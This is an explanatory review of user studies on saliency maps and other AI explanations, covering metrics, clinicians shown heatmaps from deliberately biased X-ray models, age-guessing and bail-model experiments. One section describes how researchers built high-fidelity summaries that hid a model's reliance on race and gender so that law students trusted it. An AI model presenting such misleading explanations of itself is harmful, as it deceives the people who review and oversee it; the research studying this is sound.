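Researchers can get three different rankings of saliency methods by measuring how much people trust them, how well people perform with them and how they score on mathematical metrics. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation in all three ways. The analysis covered 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology, each of whom saw only one kind of map.

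All of them judged the same network, a ResNet-50, on 12 ImageNet classes. For each class, they saw three photographs with their maps and estimated the network's accuracy on that class from 0 to 100%. They also predicted which of six other photographs the network would classify correctly. At the end, they answered questionnaires about trust and satisfaction.

| | Trust in the network (1–5) | Satisfaction with the maps (1–5) | Average error in estimating accuracy | Wrong predictions | Best on how many of 7 metrics |
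|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 3.98 | 18.1 points | 37% | 2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3.19 | 3.91 | 20.3 points | 39% | 4 |
| LIME | 3.27 | 3.87 | 21.3 points | 40% | 1 |

Neither trust nor satisfaction differed significantly between the groups. People who saw Grad-CAM maps estimated accuracy significantly better than the other groups. They also made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group, but not significantly fewer than the Guided Backpropagation group. Guided Backpropagation did best on the metrics, even though its maps hardly change when a network's trained weights are randomized. None of the seven metrics tested for that.

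The study had no group without maps, so it shows only that Grad-CAM was more useful than the other two. An error rate of 37% is also high. ResNet-50 is right about 76% of the time on ImageNet, so if the photographs were typical, someone who always predicted that the model was right would have been wrong about 24% of the time.

The three maps received equal trust ratings, but they may not be equally good for deciding whether to trust a network. Everyone judged the same network, so the ratings could not show whether people's trust was deserved.

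### High trust in the less accurate networks

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, the networks did differ in quality, but the trust ratings did not follow their ordinary accuracy. The 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from an ordinary network, one with adversarial training, and one that combined adversarial training with a step that smooths the network's feature maps. Adversarial training uses pictures altered to make the network fail, so that it learns to resist such alterations. The accuracy figures below are for CIFAR-10, one of the study's two sets of pictures, while the trust ratings cover both.

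| | Average trust (1–5) | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.02 | 90.9% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training | 3.08 | 80.5% | 54.3% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 3.14 | 80.8% | 53.9% |

People trusted the ordinary network least, although it was right most often on ordinary pictures and so deserved the most trust from users who need only that kind of accuracy. The ratings were in roughly the right order for users who need a network that withstands tampering, because the two adversarially trained networks deserved more trust for that purpose.

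The students' comments suggest that they weren't considering either kind of accuracy. They described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy and praised the smoothed ones for clarity. When they compared all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand. The experiment is good evidence that training affects how convincing a map looks, but it can't show that people detected which network was more reliable. The Grad-CAM study raised the same doubt because VGG-16's maps were crisp.

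### Can a metric replace a user study?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often rate saliency maps with automatic metrics. One common kind measures localisation, or how well a map matches a box that a person has drawn around the object. If M is the highlighted area and B is the box, intersection over union is

IoU = area(M ∩ B) / area(M ∪ B).

If the map highlights 40 squares of a grid, the box contains 60, and they share 30, the IoU is 30/70, or 0.43. The pointing game tests only whether the map's brightest point is inside the box. Its energy-based version measures the share of the map's total brightness inside the box. If the highlighted squares are equally bright, that share is 30/40, or 0.75.

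In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues checked whether people judged the classifier's answers more accurately when the heatmap matched the box more closely. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with three localisation metrics were between 0.15 and 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of map, so the accuracy figures for single photographs are noisy, which makes any real correlation look weaker. But in HIVE, Kim and colleagues also found that localisation was almost unrelated to workers' confidence and had no meaningful relationship with the workers' choices among four maps.

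Another kind of metric measures faithfulness, which is how well a map identifies the pixels the network depends on. The deletion metric blacks out pixels from the brightest on the map to the darkest and records how quickly the class probability falls. A faster fall means a more faithful map. Colin and colleagues compared this metric with their utility scores and found a weak relationship that may even be negative. Some methods that did best on deletion were among the least useful to people.

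The results of Kares and colleagues are more mixed. In the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation groups, people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had more of their brightness inside the box. Better deletion scores went with better estimates in the LIME and Guided Backpropagation groups. For several other metrics, worse scores went with better estimates. For instance, people did better with maps that changed more when the picture changed slightly, which counts as a fault under that metric.

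These associations come from only 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not between classes. Someone who guessed 75% every time would do well on classes where the network's accuracy was near 75%, whatever the maps looked like. If those classes also had well-placed maps, the metric would seem to predict understanding.

An automatic test may be a better substitute for human viewers if it is closer to what people do with a map. Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, had people and a network classify photographs with only the most important regions visible. The regions chosen by Grad-CAM made indoor scenes and landscapes easy for both to classify, but not single objects. XRAI, another saliency method, produced the reverse pattern. People and the network no longer agreed when other people had chosen the regions, so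 this test can't replace human viewers in general.

### A review of 68 user studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance with images. Of these, 47 compared showing people a map with showing them no explanation. About 26 of the 47 found a benefit in at least one condition, 33 found no effect in at least one, and 14 found that maps made people perform worse. The counts overlap because many studies had results that varied between conditions.

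The task mattered more than the choice of saliency method. Maps rarely helped people classify images themselves, and mostly did so when the network was right. They more often helped people work out what the network was doing, mostly when it was wrong. Müller found the most consistent benefits in detecting biases, and no benefit in understanding why a network confuses similar classes.

Twenty-five studies, some of them among the 47, compared ordinary saliency maps with extended versions or other kinds of explanation. The ordinary maps did worse in 19. This fits the ImageNet result for similar examples, but it may exaggerate the advantage of the alternatives. In about half of the publications in the review, the user study was an addition to a paper about a new technique, and researchers have an interest in showing that their own technique works better.

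The evidence on bias detection includes the original husky study and both studies of defective dog classifiers, so it shares their weaknesses. The review also includes the later husky experiment by Colin and colleagues, which avoids some of these weaknesses but did not ask participants whether they would trust the network.

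## Clinicians shown heatmaps from deliberately biased X-ray models

Some of the evidence that saliency maps help people detect biases comes from classifiers of dogs and wolves. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) reports a larger test in medicine. Hospital clinicians saw predictions from chest X-ray models, some deliberately biased, and about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

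According to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article about the study, the question mattered because US regulators had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, hoping clinicians would spot flawed reasoning.

### Three planted biases

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed nine short case descriptions, or vignettes, of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants assessed how likely it was that each of three conditions had caused the failure: pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term disease that narrows the airways. Accuracy was the share of these assessments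 that were correct.

The first two vignettes had no AI predictions and served as a baseline. The next six included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. For these six, 226 clinicians also saw heatmaps and 231 did not. The last vignette included a hypothetical colleague's opinion instead of a model's prediction.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists the biases. Each clinician met only one of them. The biased model always gave a high likelihood of

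- pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older,
- heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, or
- COPD if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

Clinicians saw one faulty prediction alongside standard predictions for the other two conditions. Old age and obesity do make pneumonia and heart failure more likely, so the first two biases may have been harder to suspect than the one based on the filter, which had nothing to do with the patient.

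For the pneumonia bias, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heatmap for one patient highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, because features such as bone density indicate age. The standard model's heatmap for a patient with pneumonia highlighted the lung. In an interview in The Hospitalist, Jabbour said the team thought the biased model's heatmaps were obviously wrong, since the model used only areas unrelated to the disease. The team expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

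### Almost the same loss with heatmaps as without

| | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% | | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

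(The interval for the baseline itself is 68.3% to 77.8%.)

Under the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A modest benefit is possible, but if clinicians had recognised and ignored the faulty predictions, their accuracy should have been near 73%. That would have been a gain of about 11 points, well above the top of the interval.

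Heatmaps also did little to make clinicians' accuracy less dependent on the model's quality. Clinicians were 14.2 points less accurate with the biased model than with the standard one when they saw no heatmaps, and 13.5 points less accurate when they did. Under the standard model, heatmaps added an extra 1.5 points, which is also small compared with the uncertainty in the two estimates.

Most of the loss under the biased model was in specificity, the share of patients without a condition for whom clinicians correctly ruled it out. This is consistent with clinicians adopting the model's false alarms.

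### Noticing, interpreting or acting

The heatmaps of the sound and biased models differed in a way that was relevant to the models' quality, so the failure came when clinicians used them. Clinicians may not have noticed the difference, may not have understood what it meant, or may have understood it without changing their diagnosis. Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but there is other evidence on each.

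Some clinicians may hardly have looked at the heatmaps, since they also had symptoms, laboratory results and the X-ray itself to consider. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies with clinicians, cites an eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues in which physicians did not pay more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

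Clinicians who did look at the heatmaps had to work out that highlighted bones meant the model was ignoring the lungs, so its prediction was poor evidence of pneumonia. Many probably lacked the background for this. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and that only 31.6% had used clinical decision support tools before. A clinician who thinks a model's errors are random has little reason to suspect that it will overdiagnose pneumonia in every patient over 80. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers suggested that clinicians may need training with explanations, and that images may be a poor way to convey what a model is doing.

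The 66.7% figure does not prove that ignorance caused the failure. Testing this explanation would require teaching some clinicians about bias beforehand and comparing their accuracy with the others'. The teaching might also make clinicians judge sound models more harshly, as the warning did for some participants in the dog studies.

Clinicians may also have understood the heatmap and still followed the prediction, much as some participants in the dog studies recommended a model despite its odd maps. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier research in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it in practice. A heatmap over the spine is a reason to ignore the model, but clinicians must then judge for themselves whether the patient has pneumonia. Discounting the prediction is hard when they are unsure of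 that judgement, and these clinicians were wrong about a quarter of the time without AI.

The clinicians seem most likely to have gone wrong in interpreting the heatmaps, because the researchers tried to make the heatmaps conspicuous and few participants knew about bias. A follow-up study could check this by asking clinicians, after each vignette, which region the model had used and whether that was a good reason for its prediction.

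The trial was a web survey, so no patient was at risk, and its participants were younger than average, with a median age of 34. An accompanying editorial warned that time pressure in real hospitals would probably make errors from over-reliance worse. A real biased model might also combine signs of age with signs of disease, and its heatmap could cover the lungs as well as the bones. Clinicians would presumably find that bias harder to recognise than in the trial's heatmaps that left out the lungs altogether.

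### When a bad explanation exposes a wrong answer

In the X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, written reasons led doctors and medical students to accept wrong AI findings, but the study also shows that explanations can help clinicians catch mistakes. Three radiologists rated how clinically correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's finding was correct, so an explanation could be poor or convincing whether or not the finding was right.

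Averaged over all cases, participants were about equally accurate with saliency maps, written reasons, both together or no explanation. These averages combined opposite effects. When right findings came with good explanations and wrong findings with poor ones, participants were 6.3 percentage points more accurate with both a map and a written reason than with no explanation, 4.5 points more accurate than with the map alone and 7.1 points more accurate than with the written reason alone. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the poor explanations helped clinicians identify the error.

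Saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points when a good map accompanied a wrong finding or a poor map accompanied a correct one. Good written explanations of wrong findings made people 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did.

By this standard, the heatmaps in the JAMA study should have helped, because the biased predictions came with visibly bad explanations. The difference in results may come from the task. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study judged one finding at a time and rated how useful each explanation had been in deciding whether the AI was right, which encouraged them to examine the explanations. The researchers also doubled the pay of the top 20% of performers. Jabbour and colleagues' participants had to weigh three possible causes using several kinds of evidence.

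Clinicians can't tell in advance whether a particular explanation will help or mislead them. The value of explanations in practice therefore depends on how often wrong answers come with poor explanations. Kayser and colleagues chose their cases to cover the range of explanation quality evenly, so their study does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Marked regions and step-by-step reasoning

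A box drawn around the important part of an X-ray is simpler than a heatmap and gives much the same information. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2024 trial in which 220 physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw a box around the relevant region, and the rest saw an example-based explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis.

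| | Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marked region | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical X-ray for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped significantly when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference between the two explanations could easily be due to chance, and physicians made the wrong diagnosis about three-quarters of the time with either one. They accepted advice more readily with boxes, whether or not it was correct. The trial had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether adding either kind was better than giving the advice alone.

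Physicians' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations keep them from trusting false diagnoses. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who rated a box combined with a written report above the other explanations for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Yet half of them trusted false diagnoses across all the explanations tested.

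The trial by Spitzer and colleagues found a clearer benefit from text. Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors.

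However, radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis, which doesn't support that explanation very well. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. That restriction also removed cases in which AI support had made a larger difference.

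### More trust, but little protection against errors

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, 37 of them with feature attribution. Most were small, with a median of ten clinicians. Explanations raised trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and only two found that they did.

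Larger studies in the review give little support to heatmaps:

- Jin and colleagues tested 35 neurosurgeons on brain scans. Accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The maps' contribution was not significant, and 31% of the changes they prompted were incorrect.
- Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions. Accuracy was lower with the more detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the system.
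- Carlile and colleagues introduced a model with Grad-CAM maps into an emergency department, where 45 physicians used it on chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. The physicians did not change their diagnoses.

Ud Din and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues that did not meet the review's criteria, because people had designed the explanations by hand. In 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists reading mammograms, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, even when the researchers added numerical information.

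*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises the wider evidence similarly. Almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

Ud Din and colleagues consider example-based explanations more promising. Cabitza and colleagues showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another study, they gave ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved accuracy and helped the clinicians trust the AI more appropriately. Both groups were very small, and the review's strongest evidence for examples comes from 118 people who were not medical experts.

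The weak results for comparison images in the 2024 X-ray trial don't necessarily contradict this, because a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis shows only what supports the AI's answer. Evidence against the diagnosis gives the clinician a reason to reject it. If that difference matters, clinicians need to see what the alternatives would look like as well as similar images. No large clinical trial in the review tested this directly.

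### Which expertise helps

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* reports that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly, in a 2023 study by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. That study's title indicates that the benefit came from correct advice.

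Wrong advice also misleads less experienced readers more. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
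|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a study without wrong suggestions would have shown little of the advantage of experience. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

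In the 2024 X-ray trial, when the AI's advice was right, marked regions worked better than comparison images for non-radiologists only if the AI reported high confidence, and for radiologists only if it reported low confidence. Non-radiologists may have been especially willing to accept a confident answer when a marked region supported it.

The difference between lay people and physicians in the trials by Xu and colleagues fits the same broad pattern, but the two groups did different tasks, so the difference may not be due to expertise.

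The clinicians in the JAMA study probably had the medical knowledge they needed, since anyone who treats respiratory failure knows that pneumonia affects the lungs and not the collarbones. But using a heatmap to reject a model also takes some knowledge of how models fail, which years of practice with patients do not necessarily provide.

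## Explanations that carry no useful information: an age-guessing trial and a bar-exam trial

In the hospital trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians saw faulty predictions and odd heatmaps together, so they were reacting to both. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, kept the predictions the same and changed only the maps. They asked 1,058 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to guess people's ages from photographs, and most groups had help from a neural network. They wanted to know whether people would rely on the network less when its map plainly made no sense.

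### One network's guesses with three kinds of map

People and networks are both fairly good at guessing ages, and they often disagree. This network was off by 5.24 years on average on the dataset's test photographs, and it came closer than earlier human guesses 46.9% of the time. Each worker judged about ten photographs. Some had no help, some saw the network's guess, and others saw the guess with one of these maps:

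- a strong map, made with Integrated Gradients from the network that produced the guess, which mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face
- a spurious map, made the same way from a second network that had learned to use the background, which often highlighted both the face and the wall behind it
- a random map, a group of blobs near the edge of the picture that came from no network at all

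To train the second network, the researchers changed the brightness of everything outside the face according to the person's age. They multiplied the pixel values by

α = 0.25 + 0.0475 × age,

which is 1.2 for a 20-year-old and 3.1 for a 60-year-old. On these altered pictures, the second network was off by only 4.58 years, because it could partly read the age from the background.

Workers in all three map groups saw guesses from the first network, so any difference between the groups must come from the maps. The design measures whether a faulty map makes people trust a guess less, as it should if they believe the map explains the guess. It can't measure calibrated trust, because the network deserved the same trust in every group.

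Chu and colleagues measured trust by behaviour, as the distance in years between a worker's guess and the network's. A smaller distance means more trust. If the network guesses 40 and the worker answers 43, the distance is 3. They used a regression to adjust for the age of the person in the photograph and for differences between workers and between photographs.

| Shown with the photograph | Average error (years) | Change in distance from the network's guess (years) | 95% interval | Rating of the maps (1–7) |
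|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | | | |
| Network's guess | 8.4 | (baseline: 3.7) | | |
| Guess and strong map | 8.0 | −0.4 | −1.1 to 0.4 | 5.37 |
| Guess and spurious map | 8.5 | +0.5 | −0.4 to 1.2 | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | +0.5 | −0.3 to 1.5 | 4.71 |

The network's guesses made workers more accurate, but the maps had no significant further effect on accuracy or trust. Another group saw no maps, but the network was presented to them as "Pat", with a picture of a robot. Their average error was 8.0 years, the same as that of the group shown the strong maps.

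The study's design makes the high ratings for the random maps less surprising. The question asked both how easy the maps were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, and a blob in a corner is easy to understand. Workers also saw only one kind of map, so they had nothing to compare it with.

Some workers noticed the problem. One described the highlighting as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the network had done a poor job of recognising faces, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Unlike in the dog studies, following the model despite an odd map was a good decision here, because its guesses helped. The workers had also read a description of how well the network performed. Chu and colleagues hid this description from two further groups, expecting the faulty maps to affect trust more, but the maps still had no significant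 effect.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The trial did not rule out an effect of faulty maps. According to the intervals, random maps could have pushed workers up to 1.5 years further from the network's guess, about 40% of the baseline distance, and strong maps could have brought them up to 1.1 years closer, about 30%. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that such effects would be sizable.

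They calculated that the number of guesses they collected gave them a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference between groups. The published intervals suggest that the chance was lower for trust. The interval for random maps is 1.8 years wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.46 years, and the standard error for spurious maps is about 0.41 years by the same method. With errors of that size, a real one-year effect would reach significance only about 60% to 70% of the time before correction for multiple comparisons, and less often after it.

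The best comparison for discriminability is between the strong maps and the faulty ones. Workers' guesses were about 0.9 years further from the network's with either faulty map than with the strong map. Chu and colleagues found none of these differences significant. If the groups were about equally variable, the 95% interval for the gap would run from roughly 0.1 to 1.7 years before any correction. Workers may therefore have almost ignored map quality or responded to it moderately. They clearly still used the network's guesses, since even those with random maps guessed significantly better than those with no help.

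Faulty maps may have mattered more when the network's guess was worse than average. In those cases, random maps were associated with an extra distance of 1.0 years on photographs that people found easy and 1.4 years on those they found hard. When the network's guess was better than average, the figures were 0.0 and 0.4 years. None of these effects was significant after correction, but the pattern makes sense because an odd map next to an implausible age gives a worker two reasons to doubt the network.

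### Meaningless highlights on cats and dogs

On an easier task, meaningless highlighting did lower people's opinion of a classifier. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier that was right either 95% or 70% of the time. Some students saw only the labels. Others also saw boxes that the researchers drew by hand, either around distinguishing features such as ears and snouts or around background and plain patches of fur.

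Afterwards, the students estimated the classifier's accuracy and predicted whether it would be right about each of 50 new pictures. On both measures, those who had seen meaningless boxes thought the classifier significantly less accurate than those who had seen no boxes. Meaningful boxes made little difference. The meaningless boxes led students to underestimate the classifier's accuracy even though they had been able to see whether each label was right.

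Several things could explain why the effect was clearer than in the age trial. People know what distinguishes a cat from a dog, but the signs of age are vaguer. The students also had to rate every explanation separately, which made them look at it. Finally, they only gave an opinion of the classifier, whereas the age-guessers could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had a reason to use a helpful guess whatever the map looked like.

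### True but irrelevant details about a bar-exam model

An explanation can contain only true statements and still leave out the reason for a decision. A crowdsourced trial published in 2026 tested this with a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam, the test that qualifies people to practise law. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. The researchers showed 83 people the model alongside three different amounts of accurate but irrelevant detail. The trial did not involve saliency maps, because the model used tabular data (a list of facts about each candidate).

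People agreed with the model 82.6% of the time when shown the most detail and 69.5% of the time in the other conditions. The extra detail gave them no better reason to agree, so the increase of 13 percentage points was unjustified, though its exact size is uncertain with only 83 people. Agreeing with a model that passes nearly everyone is not always a mistake, because it will be right about most candidates if most of them pass.

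The result also limits the argument that short summaries help because people can take in a few reasons more easily than hundreds. People agreed with the model less often when the explanation had less detail, but they still agreed more than two-thirds of the time, even though the model was blatantly discriminatory. Shortening the explanation did not by itself reveal the model's rule, but a summary no longer than the one shown could have done so by stating that the model fails candidates who are both Black and male.

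Even faithful explanations of single decisions could fail to reveal this rule. Suppose an explanation lists each fact that would change the model's decision if it alone were different. For a Black man, it would list race and gender. For a white man it would list only race, and for a Black woman only gender. For a white woman it would list neither, because she would still pass after either change. Someone who read only the explanations for white women would find no sign of discrimination.

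Researchers call an explanation with no useful content "placebic", after "placebo". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes several studies in which such explanations increased people's trust in a system or their agreement with it. In one, they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. But placebic explanations do not help people perform better. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people learning from chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones.

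Adding more explanation can have a similar effect even when the explanation is relevant. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), people were fairly confident in the model's correct answers regardless of how much explanation they saw. When the model was wrong, their confidence tended to increase with the amount of explanation.

### A summary with the right outputs and the wrong reasons

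In the bar-exam trial, the researchers added facts that had nothing to do with the rule. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, instead replaced a model's real reasons with more acceptable ones. They could do this without making the summary noticeably less accurate, because researchers usually judge a summary by its fidelity, or how often it gives the same answer as the model. For a model B and a summary E,

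fidelity = 1 − 𝔼[ℓ(E(x), B(x))],

where ℓ is 1 when the two disagree about case x and 0 when they agree, and 𝔼 is the average over all cases.

This formula measures whether the summary and the model give the same outputs, not whether they use the same features. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model outputs "yes" when x₂ is at least 0, and the summary outputs "yes" when x₁ is at least 0. The summary has perfect fidelity because the two agree on every case, but it relies on a feature that the model never uses. Two real features rarely match exactly, but a combination of permitted features can often stand in for a forbidden one such as race.

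Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this with bail decisions, in which a US judge decides whether a defendant can go free until trial. They recruited 47 law students as domain experts. Sixteen said they had in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, and the rest had at least some familiarity. The students said which facts about a defendant a model should and should not use. The facts they most often wanted included were previous jail time and missed court dates, and those they most often rejected were race and gender.

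The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring jail and missed court dates. One of its rules labelled some African American defendants "risky" if they were male and did not pay rent. The researchers also wrote three summaries of the model, each a set of if-then rules. Forty-one of the students each saw either the real rules or one summary, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

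| What students saw | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with jail and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so one answer could change a percentage by about ten points, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is far too large to be chance. The most misleading summary differed from the model on fewer than two defendants in a hundred, so comparing the two would have given a student little reason for suspicion.

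The students told the two summaries apart extremely well. If the 88% approval had been for a sound model and the 10% for a defective one, d′ would have been about 2.5, far higher than in most of the saliency-map experiments. But both summaries described the same model, so people can be very sensitive to differences between explanations and still learn nothing about differences between models. The students' reasons mostly concerned race and gender, so they were looking for the right defect in a summary that hid it. They were misled even though the researchers had told them that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

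Six other students could explore the model by asking for different explanations, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. The group is very small, but the result suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can choose what to ask. As with TCAV's concepts, they still have to know what to ask about, and race is an obvious choice in a bail model.

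### When people can see the classifier's mistakes

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, found that even faithful explanations did not lead people to trust a bad classifier. They analysed answers from 286 people who judged systems for detecting offensive tweets. The three classifiers were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. The worst had the same design as the best but learned from reversed labels, so it labelled nearly every offensive tweet harmless and nearly every harmless tweet offensive.

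Some people saw no explanation. Others saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the four that had most influenced the classifier or four random ones. To compare the two sets, the researchers gave the classifiers only the highlighted words. The classifiers gave the same answer as for the full tweet in 97% to 100% of cases with the influential words, and in 72% to 77% with the random words. The table shows average trust on a five-point questionnaire.

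| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust much more than the explanations did. Random words significantly lowered trust in the middle classifier, so people did notice nonsense there. Neither kind of explanation increased trust in any of the three classifiers.

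The results most likely differ from the bail study's because people could see more of the model's errors. Papenmeier and colleagues had everyone label 15 tweets, then showed them the same tweets with the classifier's labels. People with the worst classifier saw its labels differ from theirs on almost every tweet, and no choice of highlighted words could make up for that. The law students saw rules without any defendants or outcomes, so the summary was their only evidence. The age-guessers were in between, because they could tell that a guess was implausible but did not know the person's real age.

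This comparison is between separate studies that also differed in other ways. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their summaries to mislead. Papenmeier and colleagues tested faithful and random highlights, but not unfaithful ones that look sensible, which they leave as a question for future research. A classifier that is wrong 97% of the time is also much easier to reject than any that a company would try to sell.

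Other evidence also suggests that visible errors matter. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports large experiments on how a model's stated and observed accuracy affect people's trust. According to Chu and colleagues' summary, stating a high accuracy can greatly increase trust, but trust falls again if people see the model do badly.

Explanations may have more influence when mistakes are rare. With the 97% classifier, people who saw the influential words gave up a correct label for the classifier's wrong one in 36% of possible cases, compared with 6% for people who saw no explanation, even though they reported slightly less trust. Each person had at most about one such opportunity, and Papenmeier and colleagues caution that this measure was highly variable.

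Seeing that an answer is wrong does not always stop people from following it. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to score six job applicants for suitability, using the applicants' CVs and an algorithm's scores. The algorithm's scores for three applicants were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each qualification had counted for or against the applicant. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart, for example, showed English skills counting against an applicant whose CV listed fluent English.

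People found the low scores less expected, and their own scores differed from the low scores by about 12 points more than from the accurate ones. But people who saw the charts stayed significantly closer to the low scores than people who did not. The charts made no significant difference for accurate scores. Participants with charts felt they understood the algorithm better, though the charts had not made the errors more apparent to them. The analysis of the charts' effect was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that an explanation can soften people's reaction to an error even when evidence of the error is on the same page.

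Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied the opposite situation, in which people had almost no way to check the answers. They gave high-school graduates a language model's answers to very hard engineering-entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were right, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers. The acceptance rates given below for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

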